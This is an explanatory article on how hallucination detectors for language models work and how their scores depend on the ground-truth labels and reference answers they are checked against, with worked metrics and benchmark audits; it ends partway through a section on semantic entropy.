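# Detecting and correcting hallucinations in language models, and the problem of who fixes the ground truth

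## What a hallucination detector does and where it needs a standard of truth

A hallucination is a fluent statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, build text piece by piece, and the result reads equally well whether or not it is true. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered "I don't know".

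Hallucination detectors are programs that try to catch false or unsupported statements in a language model's output. Some compare the output with a reference, which may be a document, a database or another model's answer. Others look only at the model's own answers or internal states, and a few have models challenge one another's answers. Developers can show users a detector's verdicts as warnings or train a model on them. Training on the verdicts passes the detector's standard of truth into the model, so it matters where that standard comes from and who chose it.

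### False, or only unsupported

The definition above combines two failings, factual error and unfaithfulness, that can occur separately. A statement is factually correct if it agrees with the world, whatever any supplied document says. It is faithful if a given document or reference answer supports it, whether or not that source is right. *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difference with a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A model is asked where, according to the document, the games took place. A detector that checks faithfulness should flag "Paris", which is true but appears nowhere in the document, and pass "Mars", which is false but fully supported by it. A detector that checks facts should do the reverse.

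Researchers disagree about whether factual errors count as hallucinations. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes them. Bang and colleagues count only departures from the input or the training data. They argue that checking facts requires an authority outside the model, which people can dispute. On their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. A controversial claim is also not a hallucination if something in the training data supports it.

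This mostly shifts the authority to the developer, who chose the training data. It is also hard to apply, because the supporting passage could be anywhere in an enormous corpus. HalluLens tests recalled knowledge against Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

Other papers define hallucination differently. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also measures against training data, so a true claim that is missing from the article under evaluation does not count as a hallucination if it appears elsewhere in the corpus. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes reserving the word for confident errors. Under that definition, a false sentence would not be a hallucination if the model expressed suitable doubt about it.

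The broad definition is the practical one for studying detectors, because detectors in use look for both false and unsupported statements. In *Mycelium*, a meta-study of hallucination detection, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat hallucination as a property of the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit being judged, taken together. A given body of evidence may support a claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined. Changing the evidence, or just its date, can change the verdict on the same sentence.

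### Why models produce false statements

Developers first train a model to continue text from a large corpus. Spelling and grammar recur constantly, so the model learns them. A private person's birthday may occur once or never, but the most likely continuation of "she was born on" is still a date. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors that holds even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Later stages of training reduce false statements, but developers choose between models by their test scores, and most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks in their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting ignorance, and then only partial credit. Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the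 effect on rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

Some current tests do penalise wrong answers. One is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, which does not penalise refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, on a scale from −100 to 100. A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which the test calculates as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the description of the scale suggests, Fable 5.2 got about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Its hallucination rate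 could therefore be reported as 12% or 57%, depending on the denominator. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the test's measure, at 8%. This means that it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but it shows little about how many questions the model gets right.

### From an answer to a flag

A detector takes in an answer, usually with the question and sometimes with a document or the model's internal activations. It returns a score, which is higher the more likely the answer is to be a hallucination. Someone then picks a threshold, and every answer that scores above it is flagged. Some detectors score single claims or stretches of words instead of whole answers, and the choice of unit can greatly change measured performance. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can get a benchmark score anywhere from 0.27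 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence.

A detector produces a false positive when it flags a true answer and a false negative when it fails to flag a hallucination. Lowering the threshold for a flag generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so any single pair of error rates describes a detector at one setting only. Researchers therefore like measures that don't depend on a threshold, such as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives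 1. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers 16 detection methods, uses AUROC as its main measure.

Another advantage of AUROC is that it does not depend on how common hallucinations are. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. For one model, MedGemma-4B, the detector RadFlag has an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a rival measure that does depend on how common hallucinations are, is 0.73. That score looks respectable only because 76.5% of the model's answers were hallucinations, and random scores would have reached about 0.77.

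The same indifference to how common errors are makes AUROC a poor guide to what a user will see. Take 1,000 answers of which 50 are false, and a detector that catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. It catches 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 true answers. That makes 140 flags, of which 45, or 32%, are right. A detector with these error rates would normally have an AUROC of 0.9 or more, and two thirds of its flags are still false alarms. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that are false, $T$ the share of false answers that get a flag and $F$ the share of true answers that get one, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

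$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The same detector's flags are correct 90% of the time when half of the answers are false, but only 8% of the time when one answer in a hundred is false.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which discusses detectors in general, argues that testing a detector on a collection rich in errors gives almost no evidence of how it performs where errors are rare. Suppose 990 of 1,000 answers are false. A detector that catches 90% of the false answers and flags half of the true ones would still be right in 99% of its flags, and nobody would notice the 50% false-positive rate until the detector was used on ordinary data.

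Scientific publishing already has this problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for invented or garbled citations on 2,526 bibliography entries, about 59% of them hallucinated. It takes 2% as a realistic rate for actual submissions. The last column below applies the formula to the paper's measured rates.

| Verifier | Hallucinated citations flagged | Real citations flagged | Flags that are right, at a 2% base rate |
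|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

At the benchmark's rate of 59%, about nine in ten of Sonnet 4.6's flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more than half of the hallucinated citations, but its flags are the most accurate in the table because it rarely flags a real one. These models are now several releases old, so current rates may differ, but the calculation is the same. ICLR 2026 ran an automated reference checker and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations. It also reported a significant false-positive rate, and each false positive cast suspicion on a named author.

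### Where the standard comes in

Every figure in the last few paragraphs depends on someone already knowing which answers are false. Someone has labeled each answer as hallucinated or not, and the labels that researchers treat as correct are called the ground truth. People can use labels to train a detector, to choose its threshold, and to score it.

Detectors differ most in training, and Belikova and Rykov sort them by how much supervision they need. A language model prompted to judge answers may need no further training, and neither may methods that draw several answers from a model and measure how far they agree. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, needs a modest set of labelled answers, and a text classifier that marks hallucinated words needs many more. Supervision often raises accuracy on data like the training data, but it also ties the detector to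 one definition of hallucination.

A detector trained without labels still needs a threshold. A disagreement score of 0.7 can't be interpreted until someone uses labels to measure how often answers with that score are false. An operator can instead set the threshold to fit the workload, say by flagging the hundred highest scores each day, but then doesn't know what share of the flags are right. The threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal, which labels don't measure. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal nothing, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p-(1-p)L$ on average, which beats a refusal only if $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. The model should therefore answer only above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1, and only above 90% if it is 9. Kalai and colleagues point out that the right penalty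 depends on context, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for an elevator.

One of their experiments shows both problems in a label-free detector. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. No step uses the correct answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61% of questions, and the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%. Losing 10 points of right answers to remove 19 points of wrong ones is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Measuring these changes required checking the answers against SimpleQA's key.

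Scoring is the hardest point at which to do without labels. Belikova and Rykov write a detector's reported score as

$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}\,[\mu(\hat{\ell},\ell)],$$

where $\ell$ is the benchmark's label, $\hat{\ell}$ is the verdict of detector $d$ after thresholding, and $\mu$ is the measure of agreement, averaged over the examples in benchmark $B$. The number describes the pair of detector and benchmark, so if the labels change, the detector's quality appears to change with them. This happens in practice. When Kim and colleagues audited their own ground truth, they reclassified 27 papers in one part of the benchmark as real. Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of the 27 and Opus 4.7 eight, and an uncorrected key would have credited those flags as catches. Definitions have the same power as mistakes. Is a real paper with the wrong conference attached a hallucinated citation? The benchmark counts it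 as one. If flags on real works with wrong details count as false accusations instead, a different verifier comes out on top.

So a method that its developer describes as needing no ground truth may train without labels but still need them to set its threshold and to show that it works. For each kind of detector, the questions are therefore which of these three steps need labels, whose views those labels reflect, and what happens to a model when its developer uses the detector's verdicts to correct it.

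The need for labels may be limited. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates. At least two had to be wrong, and a reader can see that without knowing when Kalai was born. But when they asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct number is 1. Had all ten answers been 2, comparing them would not have revealed the error.

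Several methods look for more evidence by adding an opponent. "Adversarial" here covers two such arrangements. In one, a generator produces answers and competes against a detector that tries to catch the false ones. In the other, language models question one another and look for contradictions.

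## Checking answers against a reference, and how labels are made

The most direct way to catch a false statement is to compare it with a trusted source, and many detectors do this. Researchers typically make the same comparison to produce the labels they use to score other detectors, including those that don't use a source.

### From an answer to a verdict

Reference checking has four steps. The checker splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one, decides whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts. Bang and colleagues do all four in the part of HalluLens that tests paragraph-length answers. In their example, a sentence says that the flag of the Empress of Japan is square and has a chrysanthemum design similar to another flag's, but smaller and on a white background. A language model, Llama-3.1-405B, splits this into three claims: the flag has a chrysanthemum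 design, it has a white background, and it is square. These claims leave out the size comparison, so no later step would catch the mistake if the chrysanthemum were in fact larger.

A second program then picks out the names in the user's prompt and retrieves Wikipedia pages with those names in their titles. It cuts the pages into passages of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the five most similar to the claim. Llama-3.1-405B labels the claim according to whether these passages support it. If the passage that supports a true claim is not among the five, the claim looks unsupported, and the checker cannot distinguish a gap in Wikipedia from a failed search.

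The last step turns the verdicts into a number. If the evidence supports $S$ of the answer's $N$ claims, its precision is $S/N$. A model could get perfect precision by making one safe claim, so Bang and colleagues also calculate recall, the number of supported claims out of a target of 32, and combine the two in an F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With a target of 32 supported claims, an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62. The target is a choice about how much a good answer should contain, and it affects which model looks better. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama-3.1-405B (65% against 57%) but lower recall (59% against 74%). Llama-3.1-405B also split every model's answers into claims and verified them, including its own.

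Belikova and Rykov point out that the way a checker splits a sentence also affects its score, because the number of claims is the denominator. If the Empress's flag is not square, the sentence scores 2 out of 3 with the three claims above. It would score 1 out of 2 if the splitter had kept "a square white background" as one claim.

Other checkers give a single verdict on the whole answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of questions that come with documents. Annotators marked each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. One contradicted or unmentioned sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. This strictest-label rule is common, but it makes long answers more likely to be wrongly flagged. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of good sentences, independently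 of one another, would flag 40% of good ten-sentence answers.

Developers mostly use a judge model or an entailment model to reach the verdict. An entailment model is a classifier trained on pairs of texts. It estimates whether the first text (the premise) gives enough evidence for the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In reference checking, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. A verdict of "neither" means that the source doesn't settle the claim, which is awkward for a checker with only two outputs because it has to count such claims as one or the other.

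### Labels come from the same procedure

Researchers usually test a detector on a set of questions with short reference answers. A language model answers the questions, and an automatic rule labels each answer by comparing it with the reference. Even if the detector uses only the model's internal activations, its score depends on these labels. The labelling rule is itself a detector with its own error rates, because it also classifies answers, usually by applying a threshold.

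Many of these rules count shared words. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. The score is the F1 of the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers. For a question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA about which city the River Yarra flows through, the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model replied that the river flows through the city of Melbourne, which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. This reply is correct, but only one of its 19 words is in the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 0.10. ROUGE-L can also give a wrong answer a high score. If the reference is "Security Management is the monthly magazine of ASIS International", the wrong answer "Risk Management is the monthly magazine of ASIS International" scores 0.89.

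The threshold differs from paper to paper. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list detector papers that accept an answer above a ROUGE-L of 0.3 and others that require 0.5. The Melbourne answer fails both. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, require 0.7, or else a score above 0.5 on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity. They write the label of an answer $a$ with reference $a^*$ as

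$$z=\mathbf{1}[\,s(a,a^*)<\lambda\,],$$

where $s$ is the similarity, $\lambda$ is the threshold, and $z=1$ means hallucinated. Nothing in the formula refers to the world except through $a^*$. Sharma and colleagues average ROUGE-L over the reference answers, whereas an earlier rule takes the highest value, and they checked that the two versions agree on more than 99% of answers in every dataset. This detail evidently matters little. But the two rules share their thresholds and most of their method, so their agreement is no evidence that the labels are right.

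### Unsupported or false

Better similarity measures would not remove a deeper ambiguity, which Valjakka and colleagues set out in two formulas. Let $R$ be the set of reference answers and $c$ a claim in answer $a$. Write $R\models c$ if the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R\models\neg c$ if it contradicts the claim. The label for faithfulness is

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists c\in\text{claims}(a): R\not\models c\big],$$

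and the label for factual correctness is

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists c\in\text{claims}(a): c\in F\ \text{or}\ R\models\neg c\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of false claims about specific details, such as dates or names. A 1 again means hallucinated. Under the first formula, one claim without support in the reference is enough. Under the second, a claim must contradict the reference or belong to $F$.

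For the question "What is the capital of France?" with the reference answer "Paris", both formulas pass "Paris" and flag "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887". They differ on "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The added detail is true, but the one-word reference does not support it, so $y_{\text{faith}}=1$ and $y_{\text{fact}}=0$. This case is common because chatbots often add true details.

The second formula still needs a standard, because a specific claim belongs to $F$ if it counts as incorrect under the study's annotation rules. Annotators first compared each answer with the reference. If that did not settle a claim, they could search Wikipedia and the wider web and use AI tools to help, but they could not base a label on AI tools alone.

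### The same judge under two prompts

To find out how much the choice of formula matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all 900 for factual correctness, and a second independently labelled 300 of them.

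The two annotators agreed on 271 of the 300. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so Valjakka and colleagues report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Here $p_o$ is 0.90 and $p_e$ about 0.50, which gives a kappa of 0.81. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

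Seven judge models then labelled the same answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and barred outside knowledge. Another defined it as a claim that contradicts the reference or gets a specific detail wrong, and added that a claim does not contradict the reference just because it is missing from it. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the main annotator on Mistral's 300 answers. False positives are answers that the judge flagged and the annotator accepted.

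| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | False positives / negatives, faithfulness prompt | False positives / negatives, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 144 / 0 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.63 | 117 / 2 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | 0.60 | 72 / 19 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 28 / 18 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.50 | 60 / 33 | 15 / 61 |
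| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 89 / 28 | 34 / 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 65 / 43 | 2 / 117 |

The annotator had accepted 147 of these 300 answers. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 and every answer the annotator had rejected, so its flags barely separated accepted answers from rejected ones. Yet GPT-5.4 was arguably doing what the prompt asked, because long answers nearly always contain something that a reference of a few words does not support.

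Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 28 of the accepted answers. It seems to have applied something close to the factual standard even when the prompt called for the stricter one. Valjakka and colleagues do not know why the two models differ. A benchmark developer who replaces one judge with another can therefore change what "hallucination" means in the labels, even if the prompt stays the same.

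The factual prompt was also longer and more structured, so Valjakka and colleagues tested whether the extra guidance or the definition explained its better results. They wrote a short and a structured version of each definition and ran them with GPT-5-mini. The definition made nearly all the difference. Over all 900 answers, the faithfulness prompts reached kappas of 0.41 (short) and 0.31 (structured), and the factual prompts reached 0.71 (short) and 0.74 (structured).

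It did not help every judge. All seven passed a simple test of the factual rules, with cases much like the Paris examples. On real answers, though, Llama-3-8B went from flagging too many answers to flagging too few, and missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations.

Entailment models' errors are more one-sided than any judge's. Valjakka and colleagues gave an 11-billion-parameter model the reference as premise and the whole answer as hypothesis, and flagged answers with an entailment probability below 0.5. Over the three generators, it flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted and missed only 6 of the 401 hallucinations. Its agreement with the annotator, measured by kappa, was between 0.03 and 0.05. Even with the threshold that best fitted the annotator's labels, 0.01, kappa reached at most 0.40. Word overlap did slightly better, and its errors were mostly missed hallucinations.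 The ROUGE-L thresholds that agreed best with the annotator were between 0.03 and 0.07, well below the 0.3 to 0.7 in published detector papers. The answers in those papers are often shorter, so the higher thresholds may suit them better.

To test whether the true extra details caused the false positives, Valjakka and colleagues removed them. They had GPT-5.6 Sol cut the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted down to the core answer, without adding or changing a word. Human auditors rejected two of the shortened versions. In the other 138, the average length fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, with the faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of these answers before they were shortened and 32 afterward, with 45 losing their flag and 4 gaining one. So the added details account for more than half of the false positives, and something else accounts for the remaining 32.

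The study's main results rest on one annotator's labels, its generators are small by current standards, and its references are short. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and judges agreed with the annotator less on these. Among complete answers, the three best judges, using the factual prompt, disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of those of up to 32 tokens but on 18–19% of those of 96 tokens or more. Agreement on short answers may therefore be a poor guide to agreement on the long ones that chatbots usually give.

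The main result is also partly circular. The factual prompt closely restates the annotators' rules, so judges given that prompt would be expected to agree with them more. Annotators following a faithfulness rule might well have agreed with GPT-5.4's first set of labels. The experiment shows that the labels depend on the definition, but not which definition is right. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness is often the proper target when a system summarises a document or answers from retrieved text.

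### How labels reorder the detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors in labels matter because they affect some detectors' scores more than others. Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors on answers to three question sets and labelled the answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives the detectors' AUROC on Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

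| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Eigenscore | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| LogDet | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, moves from fourth place to first. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's words were to the model that wrote them, falls from third to fifth. Janiak and colleagues report that its score fell by 45.9%, but they divide by the new, lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives 31%. However, perplexity and semantic entropy both scored higher with the judge's labels on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA.

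Length explains much of the discrepancy. ROUGE-L gives long answers lower scores, as in the Melbourne case, so a detector that responds to length will seem to find hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues found that simple statistics of answer length could rival the more elaborate detectors. When they gave the models five worked examples, which bring answers closer to the format of the references, the gap between eRank's two scores on Llama's answers shrank from 17% to 4%. Format therefore accounted for some of what had looked like better detection.

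The judge's labels are better, though far from perfect. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, which Janiak and colleagues chose to represent cases where the two labels conflicted, so the results don't carry over to ordinary answers. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. People agreed with 74% of the judge's flags and 40% of ROUGE-L's. The labels also count a refusal as a hallucination, which has nothing to do with accuracy. Valjakka and colleagues' rules don't count "I am not sure" as one. A detector that flags refusals would therefore score higher on the first benchmark and lower on the second.

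Judge labels bring a further risk when the detector is also a judge, and the TRIVIA+ experiments measured it. The human labelling was hard, with documents of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six votes on each sentence, and dropped the weakest annotators part-way through. They also had a language model label the answers, and 74.9% of its labels matched the human ones.

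Chen and colleagues then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. A judge model with three worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.69 on the human labels and 0.93 on the language model's. A judge with an automatically improved prompt went from 0.67 to 0.91. Both detectors build on the prompt that produced the machine labels, so they largely repeated its mistakes, and those mistakes were scored as correct. A small model fine-tuned on human labels rose only from 0.66 to 0.71. The three detectors were within 0.03 of one another on the human labels, but more than 0.2 separated the best from the worst on the machine labels. By contrast, flipping 15% of the human labels at random lowered the F1 of the judge with worked examples from 0.69 to 0.61.

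Bad labels did less damage in training. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.03 when it was trained on any of four kinds of noisy labels and tested on clean ones. The score of the judge given worked examples hardly changed. The training results show no significant difference between systematic and random errors, although Chen and colleagues single out systematic errors in their introduction as especially harmful. Their stronger finding is that, in testing, labels from a related model can make an average detector look excellent.

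Even careful human labels can differ widely when a benchmark asks where in an answer the error is. Belikova and Rykov examined the effect of the annotation unit, which moved one prediction's score from 0.27 to 1.00. They also examined how annotators differ when the unit stays the same, using Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark of marked-up errors that keeps each annotator's markings separately. In about 22% of the pairs of differing markings, one annotator had marked a shorter stretch inside the other's.

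Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator's markings against those of the other annotators, as if each annotator were a detector. By exact match, the average F1 was 0.29 against what most of the others had marked and 0.07 against everything that any of them had marked. They propose a more lenient metric that accepts any marking inside the reference region, on which the same annotators scored 0.41 and 0.75 respectively. They acknowledge that marking a single character inside each region earns a perfect score on this metric.

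### When the reference answer is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the reference answer is right. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) observes that researchers typically treat test labels as correct, even though they probably contain as many errors as training labels. It also asks who gets to decide that an annotation is wrong.

For the first, TruthfulQA, Bang and colleagues reviewed the questions that Llama-3.1-405B was marked wrong on and concluded that more than 200 of its responses, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. Much of the problem comes from the scoring method, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answer options. A false option can win because its tone is closer to the model's own. But some of the reference answers are doubtful too. One is that recreational cannabis is illegal in all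 Asian countries, which was wrong for a time because Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the benchmark came out and later reversed course. Another is that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, a claim that some studies dispute. A third is that nobody knows who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar". Llama was marked wrong for the more informative reply that people often attribute the line to Freud without solid evidence.

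Six of the eight authors are affiliated with Meta, which makes Llama, and the other two, including Bang, did the work as interns there. Their examples are mostly persuasive, but in the audit a developer's staff decided that the developer's own model was right and the answer key was wrong. Valjakka and colleagues took a third of their questions from TruthfulQA, and their two annotators agreed least on that set, with a kappa of 0.69.

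OpenAI designed SimpleQA to avoid such arguments. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced it, limits the test to short factual questions because longer answers are much harder to grade. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google audited the set and cut its 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed many near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed another 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies use their content.

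Haas and colleagues had 1,218 questions left when they looked for conflicting sources. They checked these using models with web search, together with the original source pages. They dropped 101 questions because the wording was ambiguous or the sources pointed to different answers, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the reference answer. The dropped questions were 12% of those examined, and they corrected others without removing them. The share of questions with such problems is probably lower in the full set. When thinning out similar questions, Haas and colleagues had preferred those on which three leading models were all marked wrong, and good models tend to fail questions with a wrong answer key.

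The corrections changed scores by a few points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when Haas and colleagues removed the conflicting questions, and to 58.4 when they accepted a range for numerical answers, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe. They then removed questions that all three leading models got right, which lowered the score to 55.6. Gemini, Google's own model, led on both the old and new sets.

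Haas and colleagues also examined the judge model by having it grade each response ten times and reading the responses whose grades varied most. Extra detail was a problem here too. When asked who governed Assam between two dates in 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that his term lasted until 1950, and the judge's grades varied. In another response, a model gave the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon's classification rate as three stars a minute, or 180 an hour, while the reference answer was 200. Whether 180 is right depends on how much rounding the benchmark's developer allows.

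A wrong reference can also corrupt labels that are meant to measure factual correctness. Under Valjakka and colleagues' second formula, a claim that contradicts the reference is a hallucination even if it is true. Their annotators checked other sources only when the reference did not settle the matter. If a model had correctly answered, during the period of decriminalisation, that Thailand allowed recreational cannabis, these rules would have labelled the answer a hallucination and accepted one that repeated the outdated reference answer.

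### When the source is out of date or missing

A reference checker can determine whether a given source supports a given claim. Often this is all a user needs, for example when checking a summary of a contract or a report. If the source is wrong, the checker passes faithful copies of the mistake and flags corrections. Consulting several sources can help, because a disagreement between them shows that something is wrong, though not which source to believe. Haas and colleagues handled such conflicts mainly by deleting the questions, which is sensible for a test of memory. But a detector's score on the cleaned set doesn't show how well it handles contested facts, including the political and cultural disputes in which a developer's choice of source matters most.

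An outdated source is easier to deal with in principle, because a checker with access to current pages can correct an old answer key. But most benchmarks have fixed answers, so an up-to-date model loses points until someone revises them.

If there is no source to check a claim against, the correct verdict is "undetermined", and the developer has to decide how to treat such claims. TRIVIA+ counts claims that the document does not mention as unfaithful. Under Valjakka and colleagues' factual label, these claims pass unless someone shows that they are false. If the document does not mention an obscure person's birthday, the first rule flags the date even when it is true, and the second may pass it even when it is invented.

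Law is a harder case because a search may find plenty of sources but no answer. *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* argues that many legal tasks, such as answering legal questions or drafting contracts, may have no single accepted ground truth, and that hallucinations then cannot be measured reliably in practice. A checker can still look up whether a judgment cited by a chatbot exists and whether it contains the quoted words. But competent lawyers may disagree about whether the judgment governs the client's case, and a label on that answer would then depend on which lawyer the developer asked.

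## Detectors that compare a model's answers with one another

A detector can also work without a source, by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The idea is that the model will give the same answer each time if it has learned the fact, and different answers if it has to make them up, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

A model's answers to the same question can differ because the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. In an example from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), a model may put most of the probability on "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a", but after "John Smith is a" it will spread the probability over many professions, so repeated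 draws will differ.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more passages from each prompt. In the most accurate version of their detector, a judge model reads one sentence from the original passage alongside one of the 20 samples and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. The score of sentence $i$ is

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n,$$

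where $N$ is the number of samples and $x_i^n$ is 0 if the judge answers yes for sample $n$, 1 if it answers no, and 0.5 if it gives neither answer. A sentence that only 5 of the 20 samples support scores 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues' detector checks a model's answer against other samples from the same model. To see what a real reference would add, they replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article and kept the same judge. The correlation between the detector's scores for whole passages and human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Scores based on GPT-3's token probabilities reached a correlation of at most 0.58. The samples therefore gave most of the benefit of a real reference, at least for people with fairly long Wikipedia entries.

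### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known method of this kind in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers to a question at a temperature of 1. They also sample one at a temperature of 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and grade.

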